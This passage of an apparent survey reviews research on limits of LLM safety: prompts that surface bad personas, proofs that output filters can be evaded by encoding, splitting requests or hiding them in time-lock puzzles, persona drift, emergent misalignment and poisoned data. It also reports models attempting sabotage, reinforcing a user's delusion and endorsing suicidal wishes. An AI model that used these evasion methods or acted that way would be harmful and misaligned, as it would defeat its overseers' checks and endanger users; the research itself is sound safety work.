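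Both requirements are extremely strict. A single invalid string that the generator could produce counts as a failure, even if it would turn up only once in a trillion years. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that ordinary language models usually give every string at least a tiny probability, so they always have some chance of hallucinating, but users care about how large that chance is.

Most users also don't need that much breadth. Someone who asks for a birthday needs the correct date or an "I don't know", not a model that can produce every true sentence. The trade-off matters more for open-ended work, such as writing a biography or suggesting explanations for a symptom, where a model that made only a few safe statements would be of little help.

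Kalavasis and colleagues showed that the impossibility remains even if the generator may omit a finite number of valid strings, as long as its range of outputs eventually stops changing. Allowing larger omissions does help. Kalavasis and colleagues report that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Fan Wei eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial fraction of the language. The abstract for a Fields Institute talk on this work, *Language Generation in the Limit*, describes how the researchers now measure the trade-off by density, roughly the proportion of the language that the outputs cover. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) also requires the breadth to be timely, and finds strong impossibility results for generators that must also stay consistent. It concludes that allowing some hallucination makes breadth learnable, and that hallucination can be kept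 rare but not eliminated.

All these limits depend on the algorithm seeing only valid examples. If it also sees invalid ones, labelled as such, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that it can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable list. In the case with whole numbers, the algorithm can assume that the set is all the integers until it learns that, for example, −9 is invalid. That leaves only a few possible starting points, from −8 to −5, and further examples will settle which is right. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as support for marking bad answers in post-training, and say that their theorem does not rule out progress. But the proof assumes that every string eventually gets a correct label, and for many facts there is no source of truth to supply one, which is an old difficulty for OpenAI.

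## Proofs about personas and filters: can unwanted behaviour be trained away or screened out

In persona-based circumvention, unlike in hallucination, the user wants the model to fail and may try many inputs until one works, so a defence has to hold for the worst input as well as the typical one. A developer can try to train the unwanted behaviour out of the model, or use filters to catch whatever training leaves behind. Researchers have proved limits on both approaches, but these proofs depend on their assumptions as much as the hallucination proofs do.

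### A model as a mixture of components

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known result about training. Its framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, assumes a rule that scores every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it writes. If 99% score +1 and the rest score −1, the model scores 0.98.

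The framework treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to a text, P₋ is a badly behaved component and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The weight α (alpha) is the bad component's share before any prompt. The idea reflects pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate many kinds of writers. If the unwanted behaviour is swearing, P₋ would cover the writers who swear and P₊ the rest, and each could contain many personas. In this picture, safety training makes α smaller.

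A prompt then shifts the weights. If the prompt is a text s, the odds of the bad component against the good one become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Someone who overhears a stranger swear will think it more likely that the stranger swears a lot. Similarly, a prompt that P₋ would produce much more often than P₊ moves the model towards P₋.

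The theorem needs two further assumptions. The bad component must stay bad, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ (gamma) whatever the prompt. The two components must also stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence written by the bad component adds, on average, more than β (beta) to the natural logarithm of the odds. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any margin ε (epsilon) above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's score below γ + ε. A length of

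(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences is enough. Since α appears only inside a logarithm, training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences to the attacker's work.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the unwanted component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of the attacker's prompt multiplies that component's odds by 4. Ten sentences multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, which makes the unwanted component slightly more likely than the good one. If further training cuts the starting weight to one in a trillion, the attacker needs 20 sentences.

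| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component, starting at one in a million | Starting at one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 0.0001% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 52.4% |
| 25 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

The theorem gives somewhat higher figures, 13 and 23 sentences for ε = 0.1, because it guarantees behaviour almost as bad as that of P₋ alone.

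Some common safeguards also make an attacker write a longer prompt but don't stop the attack from working. A developer can place a well-behaved text, such as a system prompt, before the user's words. In the illustration, if each sentence of that text divides the odds of bad behaviour by 4, the attacker must add one sentence to cancel each of them. If the software generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about five more sentences, since 4⁵ is 1,024. In a conversation, the model's polite refusals become part of the input and lower the odds again, so the attacker must write enough to outweigh those too.

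Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could serve as a guardrail. For the model whose weight started at one in a trillion, a limit of ten sentences would keep that weight from rising above about one in a million. But people want to give chatbots whole reports and code bases. An input of a million tokens, which Anthropic's long-context servers accepted in 2025, holds perhaps 50,000 sentences. If the weight grew by a factor of 4 per sentence, it would have to start with about 30,000 zeros after the decimal point for the model to stay safe over that length.

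These lengths are upper bounds, so shorter prompts may work. The theorem does not show how hard it is to find one. It constructs a prompt by sampling text from P₋, a component that no attacker can extract from a commercial model. In experiments on Llama 2 13B chat, a model that Meta released in 2023, Wolf and colleagues instead sampled from a copy they had fine-tuned on disagreeable statements. Text from this copy turned the original model disagreeable after about three sentences, and a standard safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. A short prompt was therefore enough, at least for this model and this mild kind of misbehaviour. They also estimated the starting weight of bad behaviour in such models at between roughly one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, but these estimates are rough because the copy isn't a true component of the model.

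In the same experiments, the estimate of β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from good behaviour, which would make it easier to bring back.

### Whether trained models fit the assumptions

The theorem's demanding assumption is that one part of the distribution stays bad after every possible prompt and still has a fixed weight above zero. The equation for P assumes little, because any distribution over texts can be split into two parts. The theorem doesn't cover a model that writes a bad sentence 1% of the time whatever came before, and no prompt can make that model's bad behaviour more frequent. A component that was bad more than half the time would produce long runs of bad sentences. The longer the run, the less probable it would be under the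 model, so the component couldn't have a fixed weight above zero. A user could still get a bad sentence by asking a hundred times, but that is a different and more limited problem.

The question is whether real models behave like the mixture or like this imaginary one. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the mixture with personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They gave small models up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted the persona, then measured how likely the next answer was to fit it too. The probability rose slowly, then sharply, then levelled off, as it does in the illustration. A formula based on Bayes' rule predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted well how many examples it took before a model's answers mostly fitted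 the persona.

But each new example counted for less than the one before, so assuming a constant factor of 4 per sentence is too simple. Suppose the evidence grew with the square root of the number of sentences. If ten sentences were enough to overcome a starting weight of one in a million, overcoming one in a trillion would take 40 sentences instead of 20. Training would then give more protection, but a long enough prompt could still overcome it. A low enough starting weight would be safe against every prompt only if the total effect of a prompt had a limit, however long the prompt was.

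Bigelow and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it runs to strengthen or weaken a trait. Wolf and colleagues had recommended research on such methods because their theorems concern prompts and training. In the tests, steering away from a persona acted like lowering its starting weight, so it took more examples for the persona to take over. The tests covered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and traits with only two options, and the results may not carry over to larger systems.

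Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. Post-training had lowered the starting weight of unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour returned once the prompt contained enough examples of it. Their experiments with tiny models on artificial data were a little more encouraging. Light fine-tuning mostly changed the starting weights, but heavier fine-tuning also damaged what the models had learned about the unwanted patterns, though larger models needed more of this fine-tuning. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may use too little computation on post-training, compared with pretraining, to have the same effect in real models.

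None of this proves that language models apply Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues don't claim that they do, because other formulas fitted their data equally well. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) argues that it is not. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's forecast should not drift, on average, as it reads data drawn from that same forecast. This is called the martingale property, and Falck, Wang and Holmes found language models violating it in three experiments. Their result counts most against the simplest account, in which every example is an independent draw from one of a few fixed sources. Wolf and colleagues don't assume independence. They assume only a persistent bad component and enough evidence per sentence, and a model could meet those conditions without following Bayes' rule in general.

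The theorem rules out complete protection unless α is zero, in which case 1/α is infinite and no prompt is long enough. A behaviour that the model cannot produce at all is therefore safe from this attack. But training rarely drives a probability to exactly zero. A prompt can also teach the model something new, a possibility that the mixture's fixed components leave out.

### The ability to learn from a prompt

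If a sufficiently large model is given a few English sentences with their French translations, then another English sentence, it will translate that one too, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is why one model can do thousands of jobs for which developers once had to train separate systems. It is central to the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument in *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023).

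Millière argues that attackers exploit the same ability. Studies of small networks suggest that in-context learning works somewhat like training, in that the network builds a temporary goal from the examples in the prompt and gets better at it as it reads. Further training can easily undo safety training. In a study he cites, training on 100 adversarial question-and-answer pairs made a model violate its rules on over 99% of new test questions. If a prompt acts like brief training, it should also be able to undo safety training for as long as the conversation lasts. A persona could do this without any examples. The model may have learned in pretraining that certain manners of speaking go with certain dispositions, so a short description of a character could bring out all of them.

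Developers also depend on this ability when they write a system prompt. Longer inputs leave more room for both their instructions and attacks. Millière concludes that safety is "intrinsically difficult" to achieve without severely weakening what the models can do.

He acknowledges that parts of the argument are conjecture. The comparison with training comes mainly from simplified models, and his account of personas is a hypothesis. Even if useful prompts and attacks work through the same mechanism, it does not follow that a prompt can change everything in a model. A model could learn a new translation task from its input and still follow a fixed rule about weapons. As with prompt injection, nobody knows how firm a learned boundary could become.

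Millière's other explanation is that developers train models to follow rules that can conflict. They want an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an attacker can frame a harmful request so that refusing it seems unkind. In a later paper, *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), Millière argues that people resist such manipulation better because they can stop and consider which rule matters more in the situation. He thinks current training gives models only shallow habits of response, and models that reason in writing before they answer have not overcome this. This explanation leaves more room for a solution than his first, because a model that could reliably weigh conflicting rules would resist these attacks without giving up in-context learning.

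### Judging a text by its meaning

If training can't remove a behaviour, a developer can try to block the inputs that trigger it. In the mixture model, a prompt that shifts the odds towards P₋ is by definition more probable under P₋ than under P₊, so a monitor might recognise it. Filters can also check the model's answers, whatever the prompt was.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) explain why a filter that judges what a text means, rather than looking for particular strings such as words on a list, cannot be perfect. Models read and write computer programs, so such a filter must also judge what a program would do. According to Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

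No filter can always tell whether a program would delete the user's files, because such a filter would solve the halting problem. Suppose someone takes a program that deletes nothing and adds a final line that deletes the files. The new program deletes the files exactly when the original program would stop. The filter's verdict would therefore reveal whether the original program stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

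Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It also concerns filters that classify every program correctly. A filter can keep out harmful programs by blocking everything it cannot verify, just as a model can avoid false statements about halting by answering "I can't tell". Such a filter will also block many harmless programs. Virus scanners face the same theoretical obstacle, and people still find them useful.

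The next result does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user specifies. For any harmful text and any harmless one, some code turns the first into the second. A filter with access to the answer but not the code therefore cannot rule out that a harmless text is an encoded harmful one. To guarantee that no harmful text gets through, it must block every text.

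This is a very strict standard. A code that turns one particular harmful text into one particular harmless sentence is of little use to an attacker, who would need the harmful text to write the code. Attackers have to use general codes, whose output often looks like gibberish, which a filter can block. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that their proof does not cover a filter that examines the user's input together with the answer, although such a filter would still face the problem of undecidable programs.

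### A harmful whole made of harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues' argument about composition doesn't rely on the theory of computation, and it is harder to answer. Many dangerous things are made of parts with ordinary uses. For example, backup software and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, both use encryption code. A user can ask for each part in a separate conversation and put them together afterwards. Each answer is acceptable on its own, so even a filter that classified every answer correctly would let them all through.

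In the extreme case, a filter allows only two answers, say "yes" and "no". If the model follows instructions to use these answers as 1 and 0, the user can extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, 1,000 characters take 8,000 questions. The filter blocks all information only if the system always gives the same answer.

The example also shows that an attack can be possible in theory but far from a practical threat. Thousands of peculiar questions from one account are easy to notice, and a filter on the user's input could catch the instructions that set up the scheme. The more realistic version splits a dangerous program into a few large parts, but a user who knows how to combine them may not need much help. Splitting a text into single letters achieves nothing, because only someone who already has the text can put them in order.

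Still, a more accurate filter could not fix this problem, because the harm lies in a combination that never passes through the filter. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, monitoring users and limiting what each user and each source of text may do. They also describe a system that allows only inputs and outputs people have approved in advance. It would be much safer, but it would work like a large lookup table and lose most of a language model's usefulness.

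### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

A filter usually has to use less computation than the model it protects, because it screens every request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A well-known kind relies on repeated squaring. A small example starts with 2 and squares it five times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 at each step. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can use these factors to take a shortcut. Squaring five times raises 2 to the power 32. Subtracting (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20, from the exponent does not change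 the remainder, so the maker can calculate 2¹² instead, which is 4,096 and also leaves a remainder of 4. Even with a billion squarings, the exponent could be reduced to less than 20. Anyone can factor 33, but when the number is a product of two huge primes, people who do not know the factors are thought to have to do the squarings one after another.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. To hide them in ordinary text, the attacker uses a program that generates text by choosing randomly between plausible words. Where two words are equally likely, the attacker can choose the first for a 0 and the second for a 1, so the finished text has the same statistics as any other text from that program. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the word choices, solves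 the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this text from harmless text.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to cases where the model and the attacker share a secret key. The request then stays hidden from every filter that runs in a realistic amount of time, including filters more powerful than the model. They also prove a theorem about filters on the model's answers. For any model, they construct a second one whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's harmless ones. Here the harm depends on the solution to a hidden puzzle, which is meant to represent consequences that are hard to foresee, such as those of a complicated business plan that quietly disadvantages some customers.

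All of these results are conditional. Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, and a quantum computer could break the kind based on squaring, although cryptographers have proposed others. Ball and colleagues admit that the model is also contrived, since it searches its input for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. They reply that weaknesses which looked artificial in theory have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in 2016. That is a good reason not to trust a filter around a model of unknown origin, the case they have in mind, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot whose developer trained it and never gave it such a routine.

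Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems show only that no filtering method works for every possible model. This leaves open how well a particular filter protects a particular model. Developers can also run a checker as powerful as the model itself on the riskiest requests, though Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to make the checker safe as well. If the forbidden answer is in plain language and easy to recognise, an output filter can stop it however well the attacker has hidden the request.

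The proofs also do not cover methods that look inside the model. In the construction with hidden prompts, the model must decrypt the request before it can obey, so a monitor with access to the model's internal state might be able to read the request then. Glukhov and colleagues also exclude these methods from their results, but warn that it could be hard to guarantee that the methods detect harmful behaviour reliably.

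## Measurements inside models: knowing what one knows, and staying in character

If researchers can find where in a network a false answer or a change of character begins, engineers have something specific to change.

### Reading a network's activity and changing it

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (80 in Llama 3.3 70B). Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, called activations, which vary with the input even though the model's weights are fixed after training. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in this space, and the further the arrow extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

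A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used probes in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* and found that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label.

A probe only tests for a property that the researcher chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder can turn up properties that nobody thought to look for. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list of activations, x, from a few directions in a large dictionary:

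x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is the strength of that direction in x, and b is a constant. The sum only approximates x. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, so for any one token almost all the strengths are zero. Researchers call the directions features and name each one by reading the texts that activate it most, so the names are interpretations.

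A feature may be active whenever a model declines a question without helping to cause the refusal. Researchers test for causation with activation steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction and checking whether the answer changes. Bigelow and colleagues used this method to study personas. Careful researchers also test random directions, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model.

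### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that show whether a model recognises a person or thing. They took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

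In each model, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of entity. In the smaller Gemma model, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the best known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the best unknown-name feature. As expected, the unknown-name features were active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

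The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every question. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a made-up athlete. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

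The autoencoders learned these features from base models, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat versions. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training put an existing mechanism to a new use. OpenAI noted in 2022 that the people who write example answers cannot tell which facts a model already knows, and these features offer a partial way to find out.

But a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about its owner. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a feature that would predict whether a given answer was wrong. Using the best one they found in an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, they could pick out the wrong answer from a pair of one right and one wrong about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The feature is informative, but a developer who used it alone to decide which answers to withhold would lose many correct ones.

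### A familiar name and a missing fact

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how signals of this kind lead to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model that imitates the original with 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others. Because the graph describes the replacement, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original and tested it by changing features in the original.

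The researchers based their account of false answers on four names, including Michael Batkin, a name Haiku does not know. As a base model, Haiku completed a sentence about his sport with "Pickleball". As an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The graph traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant switched this group on, so declining seems to be the default. The name Michael Jordan activated features for known names and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "basketball".

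Most of the interventions fitted this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened the same features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

The researchers then asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less familiar co-author of the study, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name had activated several of the known-answer features, more weakly than Jordan's but enough to block the default refusal, even though the model could not correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy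 too. Kalai and Vempala had found no statistical reason for models to get publications wrong, and this mechanism is one possible explanation.

Engineers can now adjust the known-answer features, but no setting is obviously right. Weakening these features removed the false answer about Karpathy but also made the model hesitate about Jordan, so the old trade-off between caution and usefulness is now visible inside the network. A better fix would need a reliable signal of whether the model has the particular fact.

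It is also unclear how many hallucinations this mechanism explains. Contrary to expectation, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activity, and Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their examples "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operates in these cases but may not operate elsewhere.

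### The assistant among other characters

Similar methods can locate character traits. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a researcher first describes a trait in plain language, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An automated procedure then gets the model to write some answers that show the trait and some that do not. The trait's direction is the average activation for the first group minus the average for the second. Developers can subtract this direction to weaken the trait without retraining, or monitor it to see whether the trait is growing.

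Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, report that Chen and colleagues used such vectors to detect character changes caused by fine-tuning, and proposed steering a model during training to prevent them. Lu and colleagues extended the idea from single traits to whole characters. They studied three models with downloadable weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 characters and answered 240 questions as each one, under five versions of the instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. Each model also answered the questions as its ordinary self.

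The researchers then calculated the directions along which the characters differed most. The main direction was much the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures were towards the other. The default assistant was at the evaluators' end, about 3% of the range from the edge. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis more simply, as the default assistant's average activations minus the average for all the characters that the models fully played. This axis points in nearly the same direction as the main one.

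They also steered two base models, which had received no training as assistants, along this axis. The models began to write more often in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training refines a character from material the model learned in pretraining.

### Conversations in which models drift

To test how well models stay in character, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. None of these simulated users was trying to get round safety training. The study included 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems of the kind people take to a therapist, and the philosophy of AI. All three models tested stayed within the assistant's usual range while helping with code or writing, but drifted well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical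 conversations, whichever model played the user.

The content of a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The drift thus seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on how far the model has already moved. In the mixture theory of personas, each message instead shifts the odds of each persona from their previous values, although a position on this axis is not the same as those odds.

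Drift can do harm even when nobody is attacking the model. In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and failed to recognise an emergency.

However, a model that has left the assistant's range does not always behave badly. Lu and colleagues tested about 1.2 million combinations in which a model answered an innocent question in character and was then asked something harmful. Distance from the assistant had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, so it explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end of the axis. The angel and demon characters lie at a similar distance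 from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis is better at showing that a model has left its usual character than at showing which character has replaced it.

### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues then tried to hold the models in place with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, the software replaces the activations h according to this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

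Here v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activations h extend along it, and τ (tau) is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 5 and the activations extend only 3 along the axis, the smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2v and brings them up to 5. If they extend 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. The method therefore doesn't change the activations as long as the model stays in character.

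The researchers set τ close to the default assistant's average position. They applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and tested it on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with instructions to play a character likely to comply. Without capping, the three models had given harmful answers to such prompts 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the question alone. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversations about AI sentience and emotional distress with capping on, Qwen hedged instead of reinforcing the delusion, and Llama treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

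Many safety measures make a model less useful, so this result is encouraging. But the starting rates were so high that more than a quarter of the attempts still succeed after a 60% cut. The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. None of the prompts were written to defeat the cap. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single linear direction captures everything about the assistant. None of the models they tested was among the most capable available, and none reasoned in writing before answering. The intervention changes something that helps cause the failure, but it is far from preventing every case.

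### A narrow change in training with broad effects

Steering works on a model while it runs, but developers more often correct a fault by training the model on new examples. In the best-known case of such training going wrong, OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and became malicious on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 by fine-tuning the model on 6,000 programming requests, and later published the work in *Nature*.

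Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it also occurs with training data other than code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, then put 44 unrelated questions to each resulting model. Every set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and it is also harder to spot.

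Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, so the effect cannot come only from weakening a trained habit of refusal. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the reasoning model o3-mini received only a score for each answer. A score carries little information about how to be malicious in general. They suggest that the training used a representation the model already had.

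*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) explains why the damage spreads. If researchers add a special penalty, training can produce a model that misbehaves only on the subject it was trained on. But general misalignment fits the training examples better and withstands disturbance better, so ordinary training tends to produce that instead. The examples cover only one subject, so the model's behavior on other subjects depends on which solution training reaches most easily.

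The consequences can extend beyond answers to test questions. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who co-authored the original study, describes a model that Anthropic trained to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers used the model to help with safety research in a real code base, it attempted sabotage.

### The features behind the change

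Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen after the bad training, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Several of the others concern sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic-persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

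The same feature is strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Since a user's prompt and a developer's careless training can both activate this feature, controlling it better might help against both.

Bad training also weakens a protective feature inside the model. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), this feature's activity fell more than any other's. It is most active at the marker that begins each of the assistant's messages, and the texts that activate it have a tone similar to ChatGPT's usual explanations. Restoring it lowered the misalignment score to below 1% in all the paper's misaligned models, and the answers stayed coherent.

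Outside OpenAI, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models with downloadable weights. Steering a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Removing every story with a villain from the training data would remove much of literature, and a model needs some text about villains to learn to recognise them.

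Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code and reversed most of the damage by fine-tuning it again on just 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, because of a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice brought the score down to 0.5%. The patch was incomplete, because some kinds of misbehaviour stayed above their original level on a wider set of tests. The health advice suppressed most of the broader misalignment, but the model trained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

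Wang and colleagues caution that they already knew which misbehaviour to look for, that it was easy to detect, and that it came from a brief round of training. Finding a problem that nobody has yet noticed, after months of varied post-training, would be much harder.

Features may still be useful as an early warning. The toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the behavioural test still gave a score of zero. The test began to detect misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A developer who relied on the test alone could have approved data that had already begun to change the model.

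### Training data that looks harmless

Screening data before training is one precaution, but data can pass a screen and still misalign a model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a Claude model wrote training data that got past a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. A small research model trained on that data became misaligned. The experiment deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, and Anthropic also relies on other defences. The result doesn't show how often ordinary data would get past the monitor and misalign a model.

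Engels and Nanda (2026), of Google DeepMind, report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that filtering unwanted traits out of fine-tuning examples often works surprisingly poorly, even when nobody designed the data to deceive. For instance, one version of Gemini, which had learned from example answers written by another model (the teacher), was confused about the date. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not fix the confusion, but replacing the teacher's answers with a different model's did. Engels and Nanda still do not know exactly which examples, or which characteristics of them, transmit such traits.

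*Follow the Gradient* (2026) offers a more promising way to search for harmful training examples. It compares examples by how they would change the model's weights instead of by topic. Examples with nothing obvious in common can move the weights in similar directions, and some harmless-looking ones weaken safety training. These may include records of failed attempts to use a tool. A developer could rank examples this way and remove the worst before training.

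The effect of an example can also depend on the rest of the data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that, in small models, poisoned data with little effect alone could create a hidden backdoor once they added clean, contrasting data. Auditing each dataset separately could therefore miss the danger.

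## Experiments that try to reduce false answers

A chatbot may give the wrong date for an event because it never learned the right one, because its training rewarded guessing more than saying "I don't know", or because it misread a page that gave the correct date. Each cause needs a different remedy, and researchers have tried most of these remedies.

### Stating the penalty in the question

In an open-rubric evaluation, the question states how many points a wrong answer loses. Kalai and his co-authors had proposed this format, and they tested it for their *Nature* paper using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with answers that should not change over time. According to the guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, a program puts the questions to four leading models under different instructions about when to abstain, and grades the replies with SimpleQA's standard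 grading prompt. It then uses bootstrapping to check whether chance could explain the differences, which means redrawing the questions at random many times and measuring how much the result changes.

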